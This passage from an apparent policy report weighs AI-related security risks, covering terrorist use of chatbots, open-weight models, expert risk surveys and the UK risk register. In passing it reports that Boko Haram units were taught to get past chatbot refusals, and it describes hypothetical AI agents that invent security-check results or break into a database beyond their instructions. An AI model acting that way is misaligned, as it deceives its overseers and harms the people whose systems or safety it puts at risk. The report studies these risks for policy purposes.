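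Tests by experts tend to produce more alarming results than controlled trials. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who got strikingly detailed suggestions for biological attacks from public chatbots. An expert knows what to ask and which answers to trust, so these tests show what a model can provide but not how much of it a beginner could use. In another kind of test, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, got four widely used chatbots to produce feasible attack plans in under 12 hours each, though GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that none of the information was new. GAO thinks the same work would otherwise have taken weeks or months, so the chatbots mainly saved time.

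### What attackers have done with AI

No public evidence shows that AI has helped anyone carry out a biological attack. The documented cases involve explosives, knives and other familiar weapons.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which people used generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) describes the recent arrest of a teenager in Montreal whom police suspect of using AI to help plan a school attack. DW reports that the attacker in a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT beforehand. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism concluded that an al-Qaeda-aligned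 cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers would use it even if it gave them no advantage. Its help counts as uplift only if it goes beyond what the attacker would have found with a search engine. Help with a manifesto probably does not meet that standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether help with the New Delhi research did.

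The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation using AI comes from northeast Nigeria. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) reports that both of Boko Haram's main factions had special units that put questions to chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign operatives brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to get past the chatbots' refusals. If a company blocked one account, the units switched to another.

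Former members said AI had helped them build more powerful explosives and attack in smaller, better-coordinated groups. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved their abilities, and she does not argue that the attacks would have been impossible without it. Former fighters may also misremember or exaggerate. But the interviews show that a poor, isolated organisation can arrange training and technical support for using AI. A test with one untrained participant would not measure the effect of that help.

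Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 chatbot models in the summer of 2026, and about a third gave answers that could help terrorists. By October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models had failed the group's safety test. The two figures may reflect different standards, so they do not show that models became less safe over the summer. In either case, an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another.

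### What open-weight models change

An AI company can refuse a dangerous request, close the user's account and tell the police. It can also fix a weakness in its safeguards for every user at once. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, because people run their own copies out of its sight, which leaves it no records that might lead police to an attacker. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, often cheaply.

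Publication is also permanent. Suppose a model gives would-be attackers a 9.5% chance of at least one success each year. If the company withdraws it after a year, the risk from that model ends. If copies stay in circulation and nothing else changes, the chance of at least one success over ten years is about 63%. Better vaccines or stricter checks on people who order dangerous materials could reduce the risk during that time, but the government could have avoided it.

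If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by only a few months, as they do in cyberattacks, a company's safeguards on its newest model mostly delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. Governments could use that time to tighten controls on the steps an attacker cannot complete on a computer, such as buying materials and getting into a laboratory.

Existing open-weight models also complicate decisions about new ones. Companies often judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial testing whether the company's new Beam model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection says the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. The participants worked only on paper,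 and the company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Comparing a new model with its rivals is reasonable, because blocking a model does little good if an equally helpful one is already freely available. But this comparison can miss small increases in risk that add up to a large one. If each of ten new models makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, the last leaves them about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start, even though each release looked nearly harmless. A government could detect the cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

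Scientists can study open-weight models closely, and hospitals can use them without sending patients' records to a company. These benefits are a good reason not to restrict every release, but not every ability contributes equally to them. A model could be useful to almost all of its users without knowing how to make a dangerous virus.

### Lone virus-makers or likelier attacks?

People who agree that terrorists' access to AI should come first still disagree about which terrorists and which weapons matter most. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson think AI companies worry too much about the "lone wolf virus terrorist" (Hersman and Nelson, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, 2026).

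Hersman and Nelson's article opens with a 2023 White House briefing where Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took out a dozen test tubes. He said the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson think such warnings were justified and welcome the safeguards that followed, but object that companies and governments have paid far less attention to chemical weapons, improvised explosives, organised groups and states.

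One of their arguments is that making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, so a model that passes a test on viruses could still help someone make a chemical weapon. Amazon's trial, published five months later, supports this argument because its results differed by type of weapon.

They also argue that smaller attacks can serve as warnings. Someone who asks a chatbot about explosives today may be practicing for a biological attack, and a system that reacts only to pandemic threats would miss this. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although their factions had used AI only for conventional attacks. Tracking how such groups use chatbots now would show governments which safeguards the groups can evade, before they try anything worse.

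Hersman and Nelson argue that companies cannot do this alone because they lack classified intelligence about who is planning attacks. Governments have that intelligence but cannot see what users ask the models. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances could work with both kinds of information. They give less attention to privacy, which would be a serious problem if officials could search ordinary people's conversations.

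Defenders of the focus on pandemics can reply that they account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose AI adds five chemical or explosive attacks a year and each kills 40 people, which makes 200 deaths. Suppose it also adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 10 million. The expected toll from the pandemic is 1,000 deaths a year, five times as many. Ten million is not an extreme figure, since the World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

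The reply is sound if the probability is roughly right. But if AI adds only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths and the more likely attacks come first. The trials with novices cannot settle which figure is closer, because they could not detect even a doubling of a very small chance. The same difficulty weakens the case for putting nuclear war first.

The two sides may not be competing for many of the same resources. Testing a model's knowledge of chemistry requires chemists, who would not otherwise be testing its knowledge of virology, and it costs little compared with developing the model. A company can reasonably spend most of its effort on pandemics while still testing for other weapons. The choice is harder for an intelligence agency, because its analysts can follow only a limited number of groups.

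### American priorities before and after September 2001

The United States underrated al-Qaeda, a small group, in the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new administration of George W. Bush concentrated on threats from states and gave high priority to missile defence against countries such as North Korea. On 25 January Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, asked for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, but it did not take place until 4 September. In May the Justice Department issued budget guidance that listed gun crime, drugs and civil rights as priorities but did not mention counterterrorism.

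A week after the meeting, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in an attack that no missile shield could have stopped. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, estimated that the plot had cost between $400,000 and $500,000.

Officials had paid some attention to al-Qaeda. The CIA had run a unit to track Osama bin Laden since 1996, and President Clinton had ordered missile strikes on al-Qaeda camps after the group bombed two American embassies in 1998. The embassy bombings killed 224 people, so officials who ranked threats by present harm would also have had reason to put al-Qaeda near the top. But they could not tell from the group's record how many people it could kill at once.

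The precedent supports Hersman and Nelson more than it supports those who worry mainly about a lone amateur with a virus. The attackers belonged to an organised group and used knives and passenger aircraft rather than a new weapon. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn don't fit the amateur well either, because the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them. In both cases, the people responsible already had training, money or access.

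Counterterrorism then became the main task of the American security agencies, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly out of fear that its government would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. The invaders found no stockpiles of them. In 2018 the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy again made competition between states the first priority, ahead of terrorism.

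## What experts say when asked to rank AI risks

All three rankings depend partly on probabilities that nobody can look up, such as how much AI adds to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. For these, a government can ask specialists for their best estimates. RAND Europe's researchers declined to attach probabilities to military AI in 2024, but two later projects asked experts for numbers.

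The larger project is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the researchers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, and the experts can then revise their answers. The answers are anonymous, so a senior or confident person has a harder time swaying the others. Repeating the questions also removes false disagreements, such as those caused by two people reading a definition differently. The method cannot supply facts the experts lack, so a panel can still agree on a wrong answer.

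The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert judged only the risks they claimed to know about, except in one question about their greatest concerns. The number of specialists therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

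### The severity scale and the top five risks

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The full scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss (US dollars) | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
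| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The severity score is the average of these levels, weighted by the points. An expert who put 20% on catastrophic, 30% on severe, 30% on substantial and 20% on minor would produce a score of 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.5. The panel gave almost exactly this score to the three risks that tied for first place.

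Experts judged every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Risk | Severity score, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
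| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close together to support much of a ranking, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap. Those intervals show only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not whether the whole profession is too worried or too relaxed.

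Very different dangers can also get the same average score. A risk scores 3 if an expert is certain it will cause substantial harm, but also if the expert sees a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first risk would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second might well kill over a million people. An official who ranks by strategic impact would care far more about the second.

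Ranking the risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe would change the top five. The panel gave misaligned AI (systems that act against human goals) about a 17% chance of causing one under business as usual, well above the figure for false information. False information made the top five because experts expected it to do a lot of harm short of catastrophe.

### A different question gives a different winner

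Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but did not make the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity.

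Part of the difference may come from who answered, because only specialists judged severity, while the whole panel chose its main concerns. The experts did not agree on a leading concern. If each had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left them out.

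The same thing happened in a smaller Australian survey, the AI Legislation Stress Test of August 2025, in which 64 experts assessed five threats from general-purpose AI. The charity Good Ancestors ran the survey and describes the results in a submission to the Australian government. The charity's *Horizon 2* (2025) distinguishes two threats from AI agents. Unreliable agents pursue the right goal incompetently, perhaps by inventing the results of a security check. Unauthorised agents are competent but exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into a database to finish some market research.

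Experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm would be if it occurred. "Moderate" harm began at about nine deaths or A$20 million, "high impact" began at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or worse harm likely | Experts who expected high impact | Experts who expected catastrophe |
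|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Unauthorised agents | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control over an AI system | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The ranking depends on how officials summarize the experts' answers, even within a single criterion. Unreliable agents rank first on likelihood by the share of experts who thought harm likely, but they tie with open-weight misuse on the median answer. Loss of control ranks first on severity because it was the only threat with a median answer of "catastrophic". If officials instead count everyone who expected high impact, access to dangerous capabilities moves narrowly ahead.

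When asked about overall priorities, the experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities first, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). This threat covers AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and other weapons. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that experts put the likelihood of this threat at 40–50%, with a typical toll of 201 to 1,000 deaths a year or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%.

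Multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't determine the ranking either. Access to dangerous capabilities, with a 45% chance and 600 deaths, has an expected toll of 270 deaths. Loss of control, with a 15% chance, would have the same expected toll if it killed 1,800 people. The survey's top category starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so the answers on loss of control are consistent with an expected toll of 150 deaths or many thousands.

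### Several dangers under one heading

Neither survey asked experts to choose between the three rankings. The Delphi study's category of weapons and cyberattacks includes malicious software, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An official who ranks by present harm would worry mostly about malicious software, and one who ranks by accessibility might worry mostly about biological weapons. One expert might think there is a 20% chance that AI-driven cyberattacks will cost more than $100 billion but no real chance of an engineered pandemic, while another thinks the reverse. Both would write down 20%, and the average would not show that they wanted governments to do opposite things.

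Nuclear stability is not among the 24 risks. The definitions mention nuclear weapons only as something people might use AI to develop or improve, and they don't mention better submarine detection, false warnings or shorter decision times. Experts could have counted nuclear war under weapons, or under competitive dynamics, which includes races between states, but the instructions didn't require it. The study is therefore not evidence that specialists rank nuclear dangers below cyberattacks. The Australian survey also left out nuclear deterrence and military targeting.

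Broad categories also have an advantage in a vote. Everyone worried about hacking, drones or germs could vote for weapons and cyberattacks, but people worried about falsehoods had to choose among three categories. If the researchers had merged disinformation with the loss of a shared reality, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many chose both. It would have beaten weapons and cyberattacks unless more than three-quarters of those who chose one had also chosen the other.

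The two risks with the highest chances of catastrophe overlap as well. Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if a person deliberately uses AI as a tool, and under dangerous capabilities if the harm could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that AI which helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. A minister who treated them as separate problems with separate budgets would count some of the same attacks twice.

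Competitive dynamics is even harder to rank, because a race between developers does most of its damage by making other dangers worse. One panellist blamed it for future accidents with autonomous AI. Another counted among its harms the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, arguing that competition leads companies to build chatbots that keep users talking. Because the category covers so many causes and effects, its 16.6% chance of catastrophe is difficult to compare with the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

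### A million deaths or $100 billion

The Delphi study counted a risk as catastrophic if it would kill more than a million people or cost $100 billion. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold. Risks that mainly cost money could therefore reach this top level much more easily than risks that mainly kill.

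Cyberattacks are the clearest case. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage every year. Even so, ordinary losses can still count as a catastrophe if experts add them up over time, since $20 billion a year reaches $100 billion in five years. Some of the published explanations count this way, treating $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level. Such losses would rightly worry a treasury, but they are not comparable to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

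Raising the threshold also left a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion. One panellist asked how to classify a loss in between.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the result this way, because catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. At the extreme, if the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the combined chance would be 21.5%, the same as for that risk alone. The researchers did not ask the experts for the combined chance, which a government would surely want to know.

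MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary for a wider audience, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action, citing American dam-safety guidelines as examples. Engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failing from flood records, inspections and tests of the materials, but the panel's percentages are averages of personal beliefs, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing them with a limit for dams makes them look more precise than they are. A government should still not dismiss the warning, because even a 1% chance of a million deaths would justify a great deal of work.

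### What would "pragmatic mitigations" be?

The second scenario seems closer to what a ministry needs because it considers how much action could help. Pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 43%, and from competitive dynamics by nearly 10 points, a relative reduction of about 58%. On these figures, a government might do more good by slowing the AI race than by working on weapons and cyberattacks, even though the latter remain the larger danger.

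That would be a hasty conclusion, because the researchers never specified the measures. They kept the description short on purpose, to avoid anchoring experts on figures such as a share of national income. The experts' comments show how differently they filled the gap:

- One assumed that companies could calm the race with "a little bit of coordination", perhaps by jointly owning an insurer that policed its members.
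- Another imagined controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release.
- A third thought much of the reduction in risk from misaligned AI would come from slowing AI progress.

These measures differ widely in cost and political difficulty. An insurance scheme might need only a few willing companies, while slowing AI worldwide would require agreement between rival states. The average therefore doesn't show a minister which measures to choose. Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates that started higher had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that experts found a problem easier to solve.

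The questions on responsibility are not much more help in choosing which risks to put first. For nearly all 24 risks, the panel rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible. This is a reasonable answer to a company that wants to leave safety to its users, but it does not help a ministry with one spare team decide where to assign it. Experts also had to combine duty, ability and influence into a single rating, which cannot show, for example, that a government may have a strong duty to prevent a race between foreign companies but almost no ability to do so.

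### Specialists and forecasters

The choice of experts may affect the results as much as the choice of questions. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database, professional contacts, referrals and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. People who think AI is dangerous are probably more likely to study its risks and more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about them. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Only 12 members worked for governments and 9 for frontier AI companies, so few are likely to have seen classified intelligence or unreleased models.

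The panel also disagreed, most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and an average can hide this. If four-fifths of a panel put the chance of catastrophe from a risk at 9% and the rest put it at 69%, the average would be 21%, even though nobody on the panel gave that estimate.

The Australian survey only weakly confirms the larger Delphi study. Saeri contributed to both, and the survey's lead author, Greg Sadler, co-authored the Delphi study. Between 78% and 93% of the survey's respondents, depending on the threat, found existing measures inadequate. That result makes it easier to justify an Australian AI Act and a national AI safety institute, and Good Ancestors campaigns for both. The respondents may well be right, but a government should want the same result from a panel chosen by someone with no position on the law.

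The Strategist compares the Australian estimates with the British government's assessments of other dangers and concludes that losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The survey borrowed Britain's method of scoring risks, but two groups of judges using the same scale may not be equally cautious. A government that wants to compare AI with pandemics would do better to have the same people assess both.

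Forecasting tournaments instead recruit people with a good record of predicting events, often alongside specialists, and ask them for precise probabilities that organisers can later check. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the top of that range.

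Most of this gap could come from definitions. In the tournaments, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, and financial losses did not count. The Delphi study's threshold was one million deaths. Somebody could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of contributing to $100 billion in losses and a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. But research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. A University of Queensland article (2026) by a member of the Delphi team compares the risk from AI with that from commercial flying. It puts AI at about 4,000 times as risky based on forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times as risky based on AI experts' estimates.

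It is unclear which group to trust. Skilled forecasters have earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they may know little about virology or missile warning. Specialists understand how a disaster could happen, but that knowledge may lead them to overestimate its likelihood. Both sets of estimates are also getting old. The best-known tournament took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi panel finished about five months before any model completed AISI's small test network.

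Governments also will not learn much about who was right by waiting until 2030. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 21% chance and another gives it 0.35%. If it does not happen, the first had given that outcome a 79% chance and the second 99.65%, only 1.26 times as much. An official who trusted them equally at first should now put about 56% of their trust in the second and 44% in the first.

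Officials would learn more from questions about the near future. A ministry could ask its panel whether an open-weight model will complete a particular cyber range by June, or how many serious breaches a regulator will record next year. It could then give more weight to the people who answer such questions well. A good record on cyberattacks would be a poor guide to somebody's judgement about nuclear war, but it would at least show which experts tend to exaggerate. The ministry should also ask separately about cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear crises, and about deaths and financial losses, because officials cannot separate dangers that the questionnaire has combined, however skilled the forecasters are.

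## How governments place AI in their risk registers and testing programmes

British officials already score cyberattacks, biological attacks and a nuclear war between other countries on the same scales they use for floods and heatwaves, a comparison the expert panels did not attempt. The public results appear in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July. The register is the open version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations.

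According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all. Seven are new. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, reports that they include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, and that officials removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the list. Officials treat AI as something that can make the listed disasters more likely or more harmful, so none of the 95 is itself an AI disaster.

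### How officials score a risk

A government department is responsible for each risk and starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario, for example, has half the population falling ill. The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks. The period is shorter for malicious risks because threats from people can change quickly. Outside experts challenge the results.

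The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that, for malicious risks, officials weigh what attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are. AI could change any of these. An agent that finds its own way through a network makes attackers more capable, while a tool that helps maintainers fix flaws makes targets less vulnerable.

Officials give each risk a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services and damage to the international order. The 2025 edition gives examples for deaths and economic cost:

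| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The different time limits make malicious risks look less likely than they are. Suppose officials put the chance of a cyberattack at 15% over two years and the chance of a flood at 15% over five years. Both score 4 for likelihood, but the yearly chance is about 8% for the cyberattack and 3% for the flood. Over five years, the chance of the cyberattack would be about 33%, which would score 5.

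### Nuclear war, CBRN attacks and cyberattacks on one matrix

The guide plots the risks on a grid of likelihood against impact:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5–25% |
| Larger-scale CBRN attacks | 5 | Under 5% |
| Medium-scale CBRN attacks | 4 | 1–5% |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks | 2 | 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 4 | 1–5% |
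| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | 3 | 5–25% |
| Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places | 4 | Over 25% |

The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes nuclear miscalculation as one state misreading another's intentions and launching a nuclear strike. This is the entry closest to the dangers that worry people who rank risks by strategic impact. Yet it shares its square on the grid with river flooding and heatwaves, and has a lower impact score than a failure of Britain's drinking water.

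This is because officials score mainly the effects inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. A nuclear war that killed twenty million people in Asia would affect Britain through higher prices, broken supply chains and refugees, so a 4 may be a fair estimate of what British emergency services would face. But a diplomat deciding which war to try to prevent would also need to count the deaths in Asia.

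The scale also doesn't distinguish between the largest disasters, which most interest people who rank risks by strategic danger. Anything that kills more than 1,000 people can score 5, so an attack that kills 2,000 can get the same score as one that kills two million. Officials also exclude highly unlikely extremes from each scenario. The 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, used earlier to defend the focus on biology, is about 0.02% over two years, a tenth of the upper limit of the lowest likelihood band.

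The public risk matrix omits the gravest military scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK, and even the conventional attack's position on the matrix is classified. Ministers may therefore rank nuclear war much higher in private than the published matrix suggests.

Officials appear to have lowered their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear miscalculation since 2025, when it was in the 5–25% band, but the guide does not explain why. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*, released on the same day as the register, warns that threats to Britain are becoming more frequent and more closely linked, which makes escalation more likely and could leave a lot of room for miscalculation. The two documents need not conflict. The move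 to a lower band could reflect a small fall, such as from 5.5% to 4.5%, or a large one, such as from 20% to 2%.

Cyberattacks score one point higher than nuclear miscalculation for likelihood and one point lower for impact. With illustrative figures from within the bands for these scores, a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 people and a 3% chance of a nuclear miscalculation that kills 500 both give an expected toll of 15 deaths. At the same likelihoods, losses of £300 million from the cyberattack and £3 billion from the miscalculation give expected losses of £45 million and £90 million. Other figures from the same bands would change these results.

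The cyber entry is also an average. In the 2025 edition, officials grouped some of their most sensitive scenarios and published only the mean scores for each group. Suppose a group contains two scenarios, one causing 5 deaths and the other 2,000. They score 1 and 5, so the group scores 3, the mark for 41 to 200 deaths, even though the average toll is about 1,000. The group's score therefore doesn't show how bad a cyberattack could get.

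For officials who rank risks by how easily terrorists could get the weapons, the most relevant comparison is between types of terrorist attack. Smaller CBRN attacks are more likely than medium ones but do much less damage, and attacks in public places are more likely than either. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* assesses that terrorists in the UK are more likely to use knives, vehicles or homemade explosives than CBRN weapons. AI would have to make CBRN attacks much easier before they became as likely as knife attacks.

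The British method is closest to multiplying probability by impact. It doesn't fit any of the three rankings, and it gives a reason not to apply any of them strictly. Pandemics stand out because they score high on both scales. An official would miss this by looking only at how terrible a risk is, how much damage it is doing now or how easily a small group could cause it.

### AI as a chronic risk

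British planners separate acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which erode security or the economy over years. They class AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks but does not score them. It argues that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are continuous and spread across many systems.

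Instead, they reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops about how it might develop, and mapped its links to other risks. They also describe an exercise that organisations can run themselves. A firm might combine AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cybersecurity staff, then work out the consequences one, three, five and twenty years ahead. This can help the firm find gaps in its plans, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide whether to spend more on AI risks than on antibiotic resistance.

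The analysis links AI to cyberattacks, fraud, organised crime and disinformation, and to CBRN attacks, because advanced models might help design biological weapons. In the short term it expects easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, to help less sophisticated attackers, which is the reasoning behind ranking risks by accessibility. It lists an arms race between countries only among the longer-term uncertainties. Its example links omit nuclear miscalculation, which better sensors and false warnings could make more likely.

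The main register covers AI through its entries for other risks. Whenever officials update a risk, the department responsible for it has to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. For a cyberattack scenario, for example, the department should consider whether AI lets attackers work faster or with less skill.

One good reason for this arrangement is that it avoids counting the same harm twice. Suppose the chance of a serious cyberattack is 12%, and AI accounts for five of those percentage points. If officials added a separate entry for AI-enabled cyberattacks at 5%, a reader who added the two would get 17%. The Delphi study had this problem because its panel could count an AI-assisted biological attack under two headings.

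The arrangement also suits emergency responders, because Britain plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A hospital with no water needs tankers whether the cause is a burst pipe or an intrusion by a criminal or an AI agent. The arrangement also lets people who know the subject assess the risk. A specialist in water systems can judge what an AI agent could do to a pumping station better than a general AI office could.

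The register already tolerates some overlap, which weakens the argument for avoiding double counting. It has an entry for water infrastructure failure and a new one for cyberattacks on water infrastructure, which could cause such a failure. Officials also added "digital resilience failure" after a faulty software update caused a global IT outage in July 2024. Presumably they thought a separate scenario would help people prepare even if its effects appeared in other entries.

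A more serious objection is that scoring risks separately could miss AI's total effect. If AI raised the chance of a cyberattack from 6% to 18%, the attack would be three times as likely but would still score 4. The same could happen to ten risks at once, and each department might reasonably report that its score had not changed even though the country had become much less safe.

Separate entries also make it hard to see the risk of disasters happening together. Suppose two attacks each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If the same new AI model makes both possible, the chance of both could be almost 10%. Noticing this requires looking across the entries, which a department responsible for only one of them has little reason to do.

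It is unclear from the public documents whether anybody has that job. The Cabinet Office says naming a lead department for each risk provides "a clear line of accountability". But AI is spread across many departments' risks, so each can fairly say it is responsible for only a part. In April 2026, four members of Parliament asked the government to release its analysis for managing chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The published analysis lists example measures, with the caveat that they may not represent current policy, so MPs could not use it to check whether anyone was carrying them out.

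The COBR Directorate, a unit in the Cabinet Office, monitors risks across government and coordinates the departments responsible for them. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced new protective measures jointly with the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the digital ministry. The joint announcement suggests that these bodies talk to one another, but it does not establish who would have to answer to Parliament if AI made several risks worse and nobody assessed their combined effect.

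Britain could fix this while keeping most of the benefits of its approach. Officials could still assess AI-enabled cyberattacks alongside other cyberattacks, but ask one department to publish a combined estimate of how much risk AI adds across the register. They could also write separate scenarios for the few AI disasters that don't fit under another heading.

### Loss of control and the institute that tests models

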